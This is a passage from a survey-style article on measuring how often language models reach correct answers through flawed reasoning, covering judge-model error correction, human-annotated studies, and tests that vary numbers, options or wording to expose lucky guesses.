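Agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right. Advani reports substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.66) among three judge models from different companies on 500 steps, but judges that all look mainly at the final answer would also agree. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) warns that a judge may share mistakes with the model it checks if the two come from the same family. Mang and colleagues' experiment has a related weakness, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, scored the training examples and judged the final results. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found no sign that Gemini favored their method.

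### Correcting a measured rate for judge error

A judge that is usually right can still badly misestimate how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning. Suppose a model gives 1,000 correct answers, 100 of which have flawed reasoning. The judge catches 80% of the flawed answers and wrongly flags 15% of the sound ones. It flags 80 flawed and 135 sound answers, so it reports a rate of 21.5% when the true rate is 10%. Only 37% of its flags are right, because there are nine times as many sound answers as flawed ones, and even a fairly low rate of false alarms produces more flags than the real flaws do.

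The true rate can be recovered if both kinds of error are known. Let f be the true share of flawed answers, h the share of flawed answers that the judge flags, and b the share of sound answers that it flags. The reported rate is

r = fh + (1 − f)b,

which rearranges to

f = (r − b)/(h − b).

In the example, this is (0.215 − 0.15)/(0.80 − 0.15), or 10%. If the judge catches every flaw, h is 1 and the formula is the same as the correction for guessing. If h and b are equal, the judge's flags carry no information and the formula is undefined.

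To estimate h and b, people label a sample of correct answers and compare their labels with the judge's. The sample has to be large. Suppose they label 200 answers, and the judge flagged 16 of the 20 they found flawed and 27 of the 180 they found sound. The estimates of h and b, 80% and 15%, equal the true values, but the 95% Wilson interval for b runs from about 10% to 21%. As b increases across that range, the corrected rate falls from 16% to 1%.

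It is often better to have people read some of the flagged and some of the unflagged answers from the batch being checked. If u is the share of flagged answers that are truly flawed, and v is the same share for unflagged answers, then f = ru + (1 − r)v. In the example, u is 37% and v is 2.5%, which again gives 10%. This avoids dividing by a difference that may be small, but u and v must be re-estimated for each model because they depend on the true rate.

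In principle, h and b can carry over from one model to another, but only if the two models' traces are equally easy for the judge to check. Difficulty matters, since Taşaltı and colleagues' judges approved 99% to 100% of the unedited solutions to Portuguese school exams, and each approved the fewest on the Turkish olympiad.

A judge's F1 score also depends on how many of the answers are flawed. The judge in the example has an F1 of 0.51 when 10% of the answers are flawed and 0.82 when half are, even though its error rates are the same. A high F1 on a test set with many flawed solutions is therefore weak evidence that a judge will do well on a strong model's answers, few of which may be flawed. All these corrections also assume the human labels are right, but Uesato and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about correct answers.

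### Skipped steps and hidden computation

Strict checkers can mark solutions down for harmless gaps and slips. In one of five rejected traces that Uesato and colleagues print, the annotator's only complaint was a blank line before the final answer, and the researchers considered the trace correct. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a step checker flagged 53.0% of 117 honest solutions to science problems for small slips. Longer solutions also contain more for a checker to flag. After Mang and colleagues trained a model with rubric scores, it showed more of its working. The number of errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, while Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50.

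A checker may be right to flag harmless errors, but they are poor evidence that an answer was lucky. Counting only major mistakes, as Uesato and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem. Evaluators can also report harmless errors separately.

But ignoring every omission would go too far. When Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the proportion of its steps that came before the first detected error, it learned to leave out the steps it was unsure of. A missing step is harmless if the model could have filled it in, but the trace doesn't show whether it could.

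The objection that the trace may be unfaithful is harder to answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a model's reasoning may happen inside the network, where no reader of the trace can see it. Better checkers won't solve this, because they still examine only the text.

This is a serious limitation for anyone estimating how many answers were lucky. It matters less for choosing traces to train a student model, or for explaining a problem to a person. The student model and the person both learn from the text, so a false step can mislead them no matter how the original model found its answer.

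## How often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning

Researchers have found flawed reasoning behind 3% to 84% of a model's correct answers. The low figure comes from people reading a large model's GSM8K solutions, and the high one from judge models scoring a small model's answers to questions about Wikipedia articles. Part of the gap comes from differences in the models and questions, and the rest from what each study counts as a flaw and how it chooses the answers to check.

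### The first counts by hand

Minerva is a family of Google language models with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) checked the 62-billion-parameter version's solutions to 20 problems from each of the five difficulty levels of MATH, a collection of school competition problems. They counted a correct answer as flawed if its reasoning was incorrect or incomplete. At most 15% of correct answers were flawed on each of the first four levels, and 30% were flawed on the hardest. The average was 8% when weighted by how often the model was right at each level.

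These rates are based on very few answers. All of them are consistent with 20 correct answers per level, so the 30% was probably 6 of the 20, with a 95% Wilson interval from 15% to 52%. The rates below 5% at levels 1 and 3 suggest that the readers found no flawed answers there, but with so small a sample the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

Uesato and colleagues tested ten versions of one 70-billion-parameter model, each trained differently, on the same GSM8K questions. They had people check 200 correct answers from each version, and the share with a major mistake in the written reasoning ranged from 3.4% to 19.8%. For comparison, they cite a rate of 14.0% from earlier work on PaLM-540B, a larger Google model that was given only a few worked examples in its prompt.

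Two of the ten versions had nearly the same final-answer accuracy but differed in how often flawed reasoning led to a correct answer. One was trained to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. It answered 77.7% of the questions correctly, and 11.4% of its correct answers had flawed reasoning. The other started from five worked examples and was then trained on its own solutions, keeping those that ended in the right number. It answered 76.5% correctly, and 19.8% of its correct answers had flawed reasoning. Training on every solution with the right final number seems to have preserved some of the reasoning errors.

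Both rates are averages over two annotators. The second version did worse whether both annotators had to object (7.9% versus 4.8%) or only one had to (31.7% versus 18.0%), but requiring only one objection made each rate about four times as high.

### Small models on commonsense questions

In *ReTraceQA*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning of seven small Qwen, Llama and Phi models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about everyday and general knowledge. The questions came from StrategyQA and three multiple-choice sets (CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and QASC). Three of the researchers, who could see the right answer and sometimes supporting facts, annotated 2,421 reasoning traces. They marked the first step that misread the question, made a false or unverifiable claim, or drew an invalid conclusion.

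The three annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84 on 100 traces that they all labelled. Uesato and colleagues' annotators reached only 0.34 on correct answers, but this sample also contained many wrong answers, whose mistakes are easier to spot.

Their headline result is that the models gave correct answers despite flawed reasoning in 14% to 24% of cases. These percentages are shares of all traces, including those with wrong answers. On StrategyQA, 24.0% of the 630 traces, or 151, combined a correct answer with flawed reasoning. Only 359 traces ended in the right answer, so 42% of the correct answers rested on flawed reasoning. The same calculation gives 24% on CommonsenseQA, 26% on OpenBookQA and 31% on QASC.

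The paper describes the percentages in several ways, but its other results support this reading. The accuracies it reports for judge models on StrategyQA are consistent with a total of 213 sound traces. If only 24% of the 359 correct answers had been flawed, there would have been at least 273 sound traces.

False claims were the first error in 62.5% of flawed traces on StrategyQA. Many false claims, such as a wrong date for Aristotle's death, don't change a yes-or-no answer. The sampling also matters because Molfese and colleagues balanced the sample so that each model contributed about equally, which gives a weak 1-billion-parameter model about as much influence as one with 8 billion.

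They also collected new traces from the seven models and had OpenAI's o1-mini judge them. The models' average accuracy on StrategyQA was 61.9% when only the answer counted and 36.2% when the judge also had to accept the trace. The judge therefore rejected the traces behind 42% of the correct answers, the same share as in the human annotations. Accuracy fell from 53.7%, about what always answering "no" would score, to 20.1% for Llama-3.2-1B, and from 72.5% to 51.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

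The judge's results on CommonsenseQA are harder to trust. The judge lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only 2.9 points, or 4% of its correct answers. Yet it had wrongly rejected 17% of the annotated CommonsenseQA traces that were sound. It may also have accepted some traces with wrong answers, which would make the drop look smaller.

### Half or more on school arithmetic

Advani reports much higher rates for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, 44.3% of Mistral-7B's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 59.2% of Llama-3-8B's and 62.7% of Qwen2.5-7B's. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 83.8%. The three models' average rates across these two tests and a set of science questions ranged from 50% to 69%.

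Advani's Reasoning Integrity Score is the average of the marks that judge models give each reasoning step: 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly flawed and 0 for wrong. Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between missed flaws and false alarms, so traces that score below 0.8 count as flawed.

Because the score is an average, the same mistake can count as a flaw in a short trace but not in a long one. The table compares traces of four and six steps that are correct except for that mistake.

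| Mistakes | Four steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| One step partly flawed | 0.88, sound | 0.92, sound |
| One step wrong | 0.75, flawed | 0.83, sound |
| Two steps partly flawed | 0.75, flawed | 0.83, sound |
| One step wrong and one partly flawed | 0.63, flawed | 0.75, flawed |

A single wrong step fails a trace of up to four steps, but a ten-step trace can contain two wrong steps and still pass. The bad solution to the pencil problem, which multiplied 6 boxes by the 4 pencils on loan, has two steps. If the judges mark only the multiplication wrong, it scores 0.5 and fails. If the model had first written four true statements (there are 6 boxes, each holds 12 pencils, there are 3 classes, and each lends 4 pencils), the solution would score 0.83 and pass with the same multiplication error.

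Trace length can also change the overall rate. If each step independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the score flags 34% of four-step traces but only 11% of six-step traces. A checker who rejects any trace with a wrong step, as Uesato and colleagues' annotators did for major mistakes, would reject 34% of the four-step traces and 47% of the six-step ones. Advani suggests that Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rate because its longer traces gave it more chances to make errors. That may be right, but extra steps also reduce the effect of each error on this score.

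The GSM8K rates are also too high to plausibly be rates of serious mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at 91.8%. If 62.7% of those correct answers rested on flawed reasoning, the model would have reached the right number through flawed reasoning on 58% of all questions and given a wrong number on 8%. About seven in eight flawed traces would then have ended in the right number, on a test where blind guessing succeeds about 1% of the time. By the same calculation, a little over one in four flawed traces ended in the right number for Uesato and colleagues' model that imitated human solutions.

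Most of the flaws that Advani's judges found were therefore probably harmless or not flaws. A judge prompt in the paper's supplement may be one cause. It has the judge check whether each step is "fully and correctly supported" by a supplied context, so a valid step would fail if the context didn't contain it. The supplement describes yes-or-no verdicts and lists different judge models from the main text, so it is unclear which procedure produced the percentages.

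### Harder questions, higher rates

In several studies, correct answers to harder questions rested on flawed reasoning more often. Wang and colleagues had people check Qwen2.5-Math-72B's solutions to three sets of mathematics problems, and the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose with difficulty. *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of mathematics solutions with human labels, includes 500 correct answers from each of two olympiad-level sets. The reasoning was flawed in 32.2% of those from OlympiadBench and 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. The rates were lower on the easier sets, GSM8K and MATH.

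Mang and colleagues found a similar pattern when human annotators checked 859 correct answers from two 4-billion-parameter models, one rewarded for correct answers and the other for rubric scores. The annotators found flawed reasoning in 14% of the correct answers on MATH, 41% on AIME, 45% on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and 53% on OlympiadBench. The order doesn't match difficulty exactly, since AIME is harder than AMC, but the AIME figure comes from only 71 correct answers to 30 questions.

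The next table brings the main measurements together. Each rate is a share of correct answers.

| Models | Questions | Correct answers checked | Checker | Flawed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva, 62 billion parameters | MATH | about 100 | People | 8%; 30% at the hardest level | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| Ten versions of a 70-billion-parameter model | GSM8K | 200 each | People | 3.4–19.8% | Uesato and colleagues |
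| Seven models, 1 to 8 billion | Four commonsense sets | 1,451 | People | 24–42% (recalculated) | Molfese and colleagues |
| Three models, 7 to 8 billion | GSM8K | not stated | Judge models | 44–63% | Advani |
| Several models | OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH | 500 each | People | 32% and 52% | *ProcessBench* |
| Two models, 4 billion | MATH, AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench | 859 | People | 14–53% | Mang and colleagues |
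| Four leading models of 2025 | 32 selected problems | 25–29 each | People | 14–48% | Mang and colleagues |

There is a simple reason for the rate to rise with difficulty. Let s be the share of questions that a model answers with sound reasoning, and e the share of its flawed attempts that still end in the right answer. If sound reasoning always gives the right answer, the flawed share of the correct answers is

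f = (1 − s)e/(s + (1 − s)e).

Suppose that e is 5%, so flawed reasoning rarely leads to a correct answer. If the model reasons soundly on 90% of the questions, only 0.6% of its correct answers rest on flawed reasoning. That share rises to 5% if the model reasons soundly on 50% of the questions, and to 31% if it does so on 10%. The share rises even though e stays the same, because the model produces fewer sound solutions.

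The value of e depends on the answer format. On StrategyQA, the judge's figures for Molfese and colleagues' seven models imply an s of 36% and an e of about 40%, which is why the flawed share is so high. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which studied how the steps in long reasoning traces depend on each other, found that models that relied on a wrong step were much more likely to reach the right answer on GPQA, which is multiple-choice, than on AIME, which requires a number.

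The definition of a flaw also affects e, because a checker who objects to small gaps will classify more successful attempts as flawed. Mang and colleagues' models answered about four in five of the MATH questions correctly, while Minerva's accuracy on MATH was 27.6%. If e were the same, the newer models should have had a much lower rate of flawed reasoning among correct answers, but their rate was 14%, compared with Minerva's 8%. The difference may be due to Mang and colleagues' annotators counting neglected preconditions as flaws.

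Whether people or judge models check the reasoning has a similar effect. Human annotators found flaws in 35% of the 859 correct answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found flaws in 45%. The annotators accepted 93 of the 388 answers that Gemini flagged.

### Size is a poor guide

In Molfese and colleagues' annotations, correct answers rested on flawed reasoning more often in smaller models than in larger ones, but the smaller models also had less relevant knowledge. Wang and colleagues found an exception on 90 AIME problems. Correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model trained for mathematics, rested on flawed reasoning less often than those from Llama-3.1-70B, a general model almost 50 times its size.

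Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Llama model's skipped steps and logical errors. One of its responses, to a problem about the sizes of the overlaps between pairs of subsets, has seven steps with headings, including deriving a formula, simplifying it and calculating a ratio, but contains no formula or calculation. It then gives the correct answer, 245. The model may have remembered the answer or worked out some of it without writing it down.

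The comparison may favor the small model. For each problem, Wang and colleagues sampled 256 solutions and checked the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. That scoring model belongs to the same Qwen2.5-Math family as the small model, so it may have been better at picking out sound solutions in that family's style. Still, the result is what one would expect if the rate depends on how well a model can solve the particular questions, which training can change as much as size does.

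### Choosing among many samples

Checking several samples per question can raise or lower the rate of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning, depending on how researchers choose among the samples. Pass@k raises it because a question counts as solved if any one of k samples is correct, even by luck.

Minerva gave the correct answer at least once in 256 samples on 84.5% of MATH problems (pass@256), but its most common answer was correct on only 43.4%. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected problems where the majority vote was wrong and only one sample was correct, and estimated that 30% of those correct samples had flawed reasoning. Excluding flawed solutions, they estimated pass@256 at more than 68%. Most of the rare successes they inspected therefore had acceptable reasoning, so a correct answer that appears once in 256 attempts isn't necessarily lucky.

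Wang and colleagues found a larger effect on AIME. They compared pass@N, their name for pass@k, with the accuracy of the single solution that the scoring model rated highest. Pass@N was much higher when only final answers counted, but the difference was much smaller once people had removed the flawed solutions. A perfect scoring model would therefore gain less from the extra samples than pass@N suggests.

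Mang and colleagues drew 1,024 samples for each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the traces. The model trained on final answers alone reached the correct answer at least once on about 17 problems (an ordinary pass@1024 of about 58%), but Gemini approved a solution to only 8 (a verified pass@1024 of 26.7%). Uniform guessing would score about 64% on ordinary pass@1024, so the 58% is almost no evidence of reasoning.

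For the model trained with rubric scores, the two figures were about 84% and 62.6%. Its typical answers improved less. The annotators checked about 660 responses from each model and found flaws in 33% of the rubric-trained model's correct answers, compared with 38% for the other model. The number of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from 251 to 304. With 1,024 samples per problem, even a modest improvement can produce a sound solution to many more problems, since each problem needs only one. Gemini's mistakes also affect the verified scores. It approved 3% of the answers the annotators considered flawed, which could matter on a problem with dozens of lucky samples.

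Using a scoring model to select solutions can lower the rate of flawed reasoning among correct answers. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions to each GSM8K problem from the model trained to imitate human solutions. When they took the most common answer and picked one of its solutions at random, 11.4% of the correct answers had flawed reasoning. When they used a scoring model to weight the answers and choose the solution, that share fell to 4.4%, and accuracy rose from 77.7% to 85.2%. The scoring model was trained only on whether final answers were correct.

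Wang and colleagues, however, found that correct answers with flawed reasoning remained at every number of samples they tried, both on AIME and on an easier set of 100 MATH problems. A scoring model can choose a sound solution only if the samples include one. On GSM8K they usually do, but on a difficult AIME problem every correct answer may rest on flawed reasoning.

### The leading models of 2025

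Mang and colleagues also tested four of the strongest models available in September 2025. They chose 32 problems that their own 4-billion-parameter model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts. Its reasoning was flawed every time it reached the correct answer. Each leading model answered every problem once, and people checked the solutions.

| Model | Correct answers | Flawed | Correct with sound reasoning |
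|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 of 32 | 4 (14%) | 25 of 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 of 32 | 8 (30%) | 19 of 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 of 32 | 11 (42%) | 15 of 32 |
| o4-mini | 25 of 32 | 12 (48%) | 13 of 32 |

These rates don't apply to mathematics problems in general, because the selection favored problems on which flawed reasoning can reach the right answer. The leading models would probably do better on a random sample. The samples are also small, so the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, from 5% to 31% for GPT-5 and from 30% to 67% for o4-mini. Mang and colleagues note that o4-mini tended to leave out steps, which made its solutions hard to check and may have raised its rate.

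One of the problems shows how much the flaws differ. It asks how many pairs of positive real numbers a and b satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The answer is one. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, with equality only when the numbers are the same. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 32ab, with equality only when a = 1/2 and b = 1.

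Claude Sonnet 4 found this pair by trial, tried some others that failed, and declared that there were no more. This method would give the wrong count if an equation had a second solution that the model hadn't tried. GPT-5 didn't check for a zero denominator when simplifying, and o4-mini made a mistake when substituting one variable for another. All three solutions count equally in the rates, even though Claude's method clearly relies on luck and a missing check is often harmless.

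The definition of flawed reasoning matters even more for long traces. Reasoning models often try an approach, abandon it and start again, and many of their errors are in the abandoned parts. In *ReasoningFlow*, about 89% of the errors contributed nothing to the final answer, whether Gemini or GPT annotated the traces. Counting every error would make these models look far less reliable than counting only those the final answer depends on.

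## Tests that repeat or change the question

To test for luck without judging the trace, evaluators can ask other questions that need the same reasoning. A model that solved the pencil problem with sound reasoning should also solve it with different numbers, but one that multiplied the number of boxes by the number of pencils on loan will usually fail.

If a guesser is right with probability c on each variant of a question, and its guesses are independent, it gets all r variants right with probability cʳ. That is 0.2³, or 0.8%, for three variants of an AQuA problem, and 0.5⁵, or about 3%, for five variants of a StrategyQA question. Scoring a question as solved only if the model answers every variant correctly therefore removes most lucky guesses.

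Real models' guesses are often not independent. A model that always answers C passes all three AQuA variants if C is correct each time, and a model that always answers "no" passes any set of StrategyQA variants whose answers are all "no". To catch this kind of guessing, the correct answer has to change from one variant to the next.

### Asking the same question again

The simplest test is to repeat the question unchanged. This exposes a model that guesses differently each time, but not one that keeps making the same guess. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may lean towards "no", was right about the Ajay River in 99% of attempts. At that rate, it would get all five of five attempts right 95% of the time.

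Repeating a question measures consistency, which is different from correctness. A model that outputs "no" for every question is perfectly consistent and correct on about half of StrategyQA's questions.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, show that repeating a single version of a question can mislead. They told models that Alice has some number of brothers and sisters, and asked how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice counts too. They gave GPT-4 four versions that differed only in the numbers, with 60 attempts at each. It was almost never right on one version and almost always right on another. An evaluator who repeated only the version GPT-4 almost always got right could have concluded that it had mastered the problem.

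The researchers also asked how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are in total. Models answered these control questions reliably whatever the numbers, so arithmetic errors and misread numbers don't explain the failures. It is less clear how GPT-4 got one version right, because a wrong method can give the right answer by coincidence. For example, if Alice has 4 brothers and 3 sisters, repeating the number of brothers gives the correct answer, 4.

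### New numbers in the same problem

In *ReasonAgain*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) automated changing the numbers. GPT-4o turned GSM8K questions into short programs that take the question's numbers as inputs. For the pencil problem, the program would calculate boxes × pencils per box ÷ classes − pencils lent. They kept a program only if it reproduced the known answer, which left 1,121 questions. GPT-4o then proposed five new sets of numbers for each question and rewrote the text, and the program calculated the new answers. With 9 boxes of 10 pencils, 5 classes and 6 pencils lent by each class, the program gives 12, while the bad method gives 9 × 6 − 6, or 48.

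GPT-4o itself solved 93.7% of the original questions and 75.7% of the variants. On the questions it had originally solved, it got 79.5% of the variants right, but it got all five variants right for only 58.8% of those questions. Taking the most common of five answers to each question didn't raise this share, which was then 55.1%.

The other 41% of GPT-4o's correct answers weren't necessarily lucky, since a sound solver that gets 5% of variants wrong gets all five right only 77% of the time. The average over the variants sets a tighter limit on the lucky share. If a lucky method almost never works with new numbers, that share can't be much more than 20%, because otherwise GPT-4o's average would have been below 79.5%.

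Even the 20% includes slips and faulty questions. Human experts checked 100 of the GSM8K cases and found errors in 8, such as negative values for quantities that must be positive. Scoring that requires correct answers to all five variants magnifies such errors, because one wrong answer key fails even a perfect solver.

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) uses up to five variants of each competition problem and reports two scores. The loose score is the average over the variants, and the strict score counts a problem only if the model answers every variant correctly. The table shows some of the results for the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions.

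| Model | Original problems | Average over variants | All variants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9% | 72.0% | 57.0% |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7% | 73.9% | 51.5% |
| o4-mini-high | 100.0% | 98.2% | 93.4% |

The fall from the first score to the last, which Yao and colleagues emphasize, has two causes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 14 points because the numbers changed and another 21 because it had to get every variant right. The first loss is better evidence of luck or memory than the second, and memory is plausible because the model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their opening words. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B fell 17 points, almost all because of the stricter scoring. It lost only 2 points when the numbers changed, so not many of its correct answers can have depended on the original numbers.

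The strict score still shows that Skywork solves many of the problems reliably and fails others most of the time. If it had a 72% chance of solving every variant of every problem, it would get all five variants right for only 19% of the problems, but it did so for 57% of them.

### Other reasons for a lower score

A model can also do worse on a changed question because the question has become harder. The best-known case is GSM-Symbolic, a dataset that Mirzadeh and colleagues built from 100 GSM8K questions. They turned each question into a template with a fixed solution procedure and replaceable names and numbers (*LPDS*, 2026), then generated 50 versions from each template. They found that 25 models did consistently worse on the new versions and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

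Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of these models. Fifty versions of one question share its difficulty, so 5,000 answers provide much less evidence than answers to 5,000 unrelated questions. When they gave each of the 100 questions its own baseline difficulty in their analysis, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight models.

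To check how much of the drop came from arithmetic errors, Długosz and colleagues had the models write programs for a computer to run. The drop disappeared for phi-2, a small Microsoft model, which suggests that it had been making calculation errors. For two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the drop appeared only with the standard prompt, and larger numbers didn't account for it. The researchers attribute it to patterns learned in training. The test used only 100 underlying questions, so a small but real drop could easily fail to reach statistical significance. All the models are also older and have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

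Rewording a question can also change its difficulty. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reworded GSM8K questions while keeping the calculation and answer, and reported that scores fell by an average of 3.6% for GPT models, 4.3% for Gemini and 4.8% for Llama. Phrases like "twice the previous interval" were harder for models to follow than plain numbers. Some rewordings made questions easier by removing an ambiguity.

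Rewording is also a weak test of luck. *The Wording Effect* (2026) includes a score that counts a problem only if the model answers every approved rewording correctly. This score is as strict as Yao and colleagues' rule, but all the rewordings have the same answer, so a model that has memorized or favors that answer can answer them all correctly.

Math-Perturb Hard makes MATH-500 problems harder by altering them so that the original solution no longer works. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts per problem. Kimi-K2 scored 94.2% on the original problems and 76.3% on the altered ones. A model can solve the original problem soundly and still fail to find the new method, so this drop is weak evidence about luck. A different scoring program also gave Kimi-K2 88.6% on the original problems, which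 would shrink the drop by nearly a third if the score on the altered problems stayed the same.

Researchers can separate these causes by adding control questions, as Nezhurina and colleagues did, or by checking whether other models also do poorly on a variant. *ASyMOB* (2025), a test of symbolic mathematics, estimates each variant's difficulty from the other models' results and uses those estimates to measure how strongly a model's results on variants of the same question are correlated. The formula cʳ is exact only for independent guesses, whereas a partly correct method may work on several variants and fail on the rest.

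### Shortcuts that pass every variant

Variants can also be too similar. In one of Yao and colleagues' problems, Alicia and Beth cycle toward each other from cities 45 miles apart, Alicia at 18 miles per hour and Beth at 12, and meet 27 miles from Alicia's city. The variants change both speeds but keep their sum at 30, so the two always meet after an hour and a half. A model that always multiplied Alicia's speed by 1.5 would pass every variant, but it would fail if both cycled at 20 miles per hour.

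Another problem asks for the acute angle between lines with slopes of 2 and 1/3, which is 45 degrees. The template also allows slopes of 3 and 1/2, or 4 and 3/5, which also give 45 degrees. A model that always answers 45 passes without doing any geometry. Varying the distance between the cities and choosing slopes that give different angles would expose both shortcuts.

A model can also learn a whole template. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on problems about Alice's family, it went from answering almost none correctly to scoring well on every version. Testing it on more versions of the same problem can't show whether it learned to reason about families or to add one to the number of sisters.

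*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic. If every 3 counted as a 5, 3 + 1 would be 6, but 2 + 4 would still be 6. In the test, 400 of the 2,025 questions kept their ordinary answer, so a model that ignored the new rule would score 19.8%. Without worked examples, Qwen2.5-72B scored exactly that, and 0.0% on the other 1,625 questions. With 512 examples, it scored 51.3% overall and 44.1% on those 1,625. The chance level for such a test has to include the questions a model can get right while ignoring the new rule.

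### Two problems in a chain

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, joined pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. In the first problem of one pair, there are 27 unicorns left, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two-thirds of those are female. The number of female Scottish unicorns, 6, becomes the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches in the second problem. Peter's locker is a quarter as big as Zack's, and Zack's is half as big as Timothy's, so Zack's is 24 cubic inches and Timothy's is 48. A model that guesses the wrong number of unicorns will almost certainly get the size of Timothy's locker wrong.

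A model that solves a share S₁ of the first problems and S₂ of the second problems when given them separately should solve about S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. If it solves 90% of each, it should solve about 81% of the pairs. GPT-4o fell only 1.1 points short of its expected score, but GPT-4o mini fell short by 14.2 points, Llama-3-8B by 27.5 and Gemma-2-9B by 37.3.

This shortfall does not measure luck, because S₁ and S₂ already include lucky answers. A model that guesses correctly 1% of the time on each problem should solve 0.01% of the pairs, and if it does, its shortfall is zero. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the shortfall to distraction by the longer text and to mistakes on the second problem even when the first was right.

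Hosseini and colleagues' control condition is more informative about luck. To build the pairs, they changed one number in each second problem, and most models solved these changed problems about as often as the originals. Yu and colleagues, however, found an 18-point fall for GPT-4o. Hosseini and colleagues kept the new answers close in size to the old ones. They also checked by hand the questions on which strong models rarely reached the expected answer, and repaired them where necessary. Yu and colleagues generated all their variants automatically, so faulty or awkward questions probably explain a good part of the larger fall they found.

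### Shuffling or removing the options

An evaluator can repeat an AQuA problem with its five options rotated, so that the correct answer (1/221 in the two-kings problem) appears under each letter once. A model that always picks C then gets one of the five versions right, and a model that guesses uniformly at random gets all five right about once in 3,000 tries.

Shuffling the options can show that a model favors a letter, but not that it favors an option's content. A model might narrow the options to 1/122 and 1/221, which look alike, and always choose 1/221, wherever it appears. To detect this, the evaluator can replace the correct option, 1/221, with "none of these". A model that worked out the probability will choose the new option, while one that was choosing between look-alikes will probably pick 1/122. The evaluator also has to keep the original version in the test, because a model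 that favors "none of these" would otherwise pass.

Removing the answer options and asking for the number lowers the chance level from 20% to about that of GSM8K. It also makes some problems harder even for a solver that reasons correctly, because it can no longer try each option in turn. The scoring program must accept equivalent forms of the answer, such as 6/1326 for 1/221.

### Asking for the error as well as the verdict

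Evaluators can't usefully remove the options from a yes/no question, but they can ask for a reason that a program can check. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) does this with 300 short proofs in elementary logic, half of them correct. A theorem prover wrote 38 of the proofs, and the researchers planted errors in some of these. Four language models wrote the rest, and any errors in those were the models' own.

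A model had to decide whether each proof was correct. If it rejected the proof, it also had to give the line and type of the first error and describe it. For instance, a proof might apply the rule that extracts the left half of "A and C" but conclude C instead of A. The researchers scored the answers once on the verdict alone, which they describe as "guessing only", and once on the verdict together with the error report.

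| Model | Verdict alone | Verdict and error report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 69% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 23% |

DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs. Rejecting every proof would score about 50% on the verdict alone, so its score of 46% is no evidence that it could check a proof. But in roughly half of the cases where it was right to reject a proof, it also reported the first error correctly, so it had some ability to find errors as well as a strong bias towards reporting them.

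Some of the reports contradict the verdict they are meant to support. GPT-4.1 rejected one correct proof, but its description of the error ended with the conclusion that the proof was fine.

The difference between the two scores is only a rough measure of luck. A model loses the point if it finds a real error but not the first one, or if it finds the first one but assigns it to the wrong type. A model that accepts a proof doesn't have to explain anything, so a lucky acceptance keeps full credit. A model that accepted every proof would score about 50% on both measures. Llama-3.1-405B accepted 84% of the proofs, which may be why it lost only 9 points. To detect lucky acceptances, Arkoudas and Batzoglou would have had to also ask for evidence that a correct proof was correct.

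### Pairs of questions with different answers

Pairing questions with opposite answers, and requiring both to be right, removes the benefit of favouring either answer. For StrategyQA, one might ask "Could Mozart have attended the premiere of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony?" Mozart died in 1791 and the premiere was in 1824, so the answer is no. Replacing Mozart with Schubert, who lived in Vienna until 1828, makes the answer yes. A model that always answers "no" gets half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs, while random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

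A model could still pass this pair by associating "Mozart" with "no". Adding a second premiere prevents that, because each composer and each work then has one "yes" and one "no".

| | Beethoven's Ninth (1824) | *The Magic Flute* (1791) |
|---|---|---|
| Could Mozart have attended? | No | Yes |
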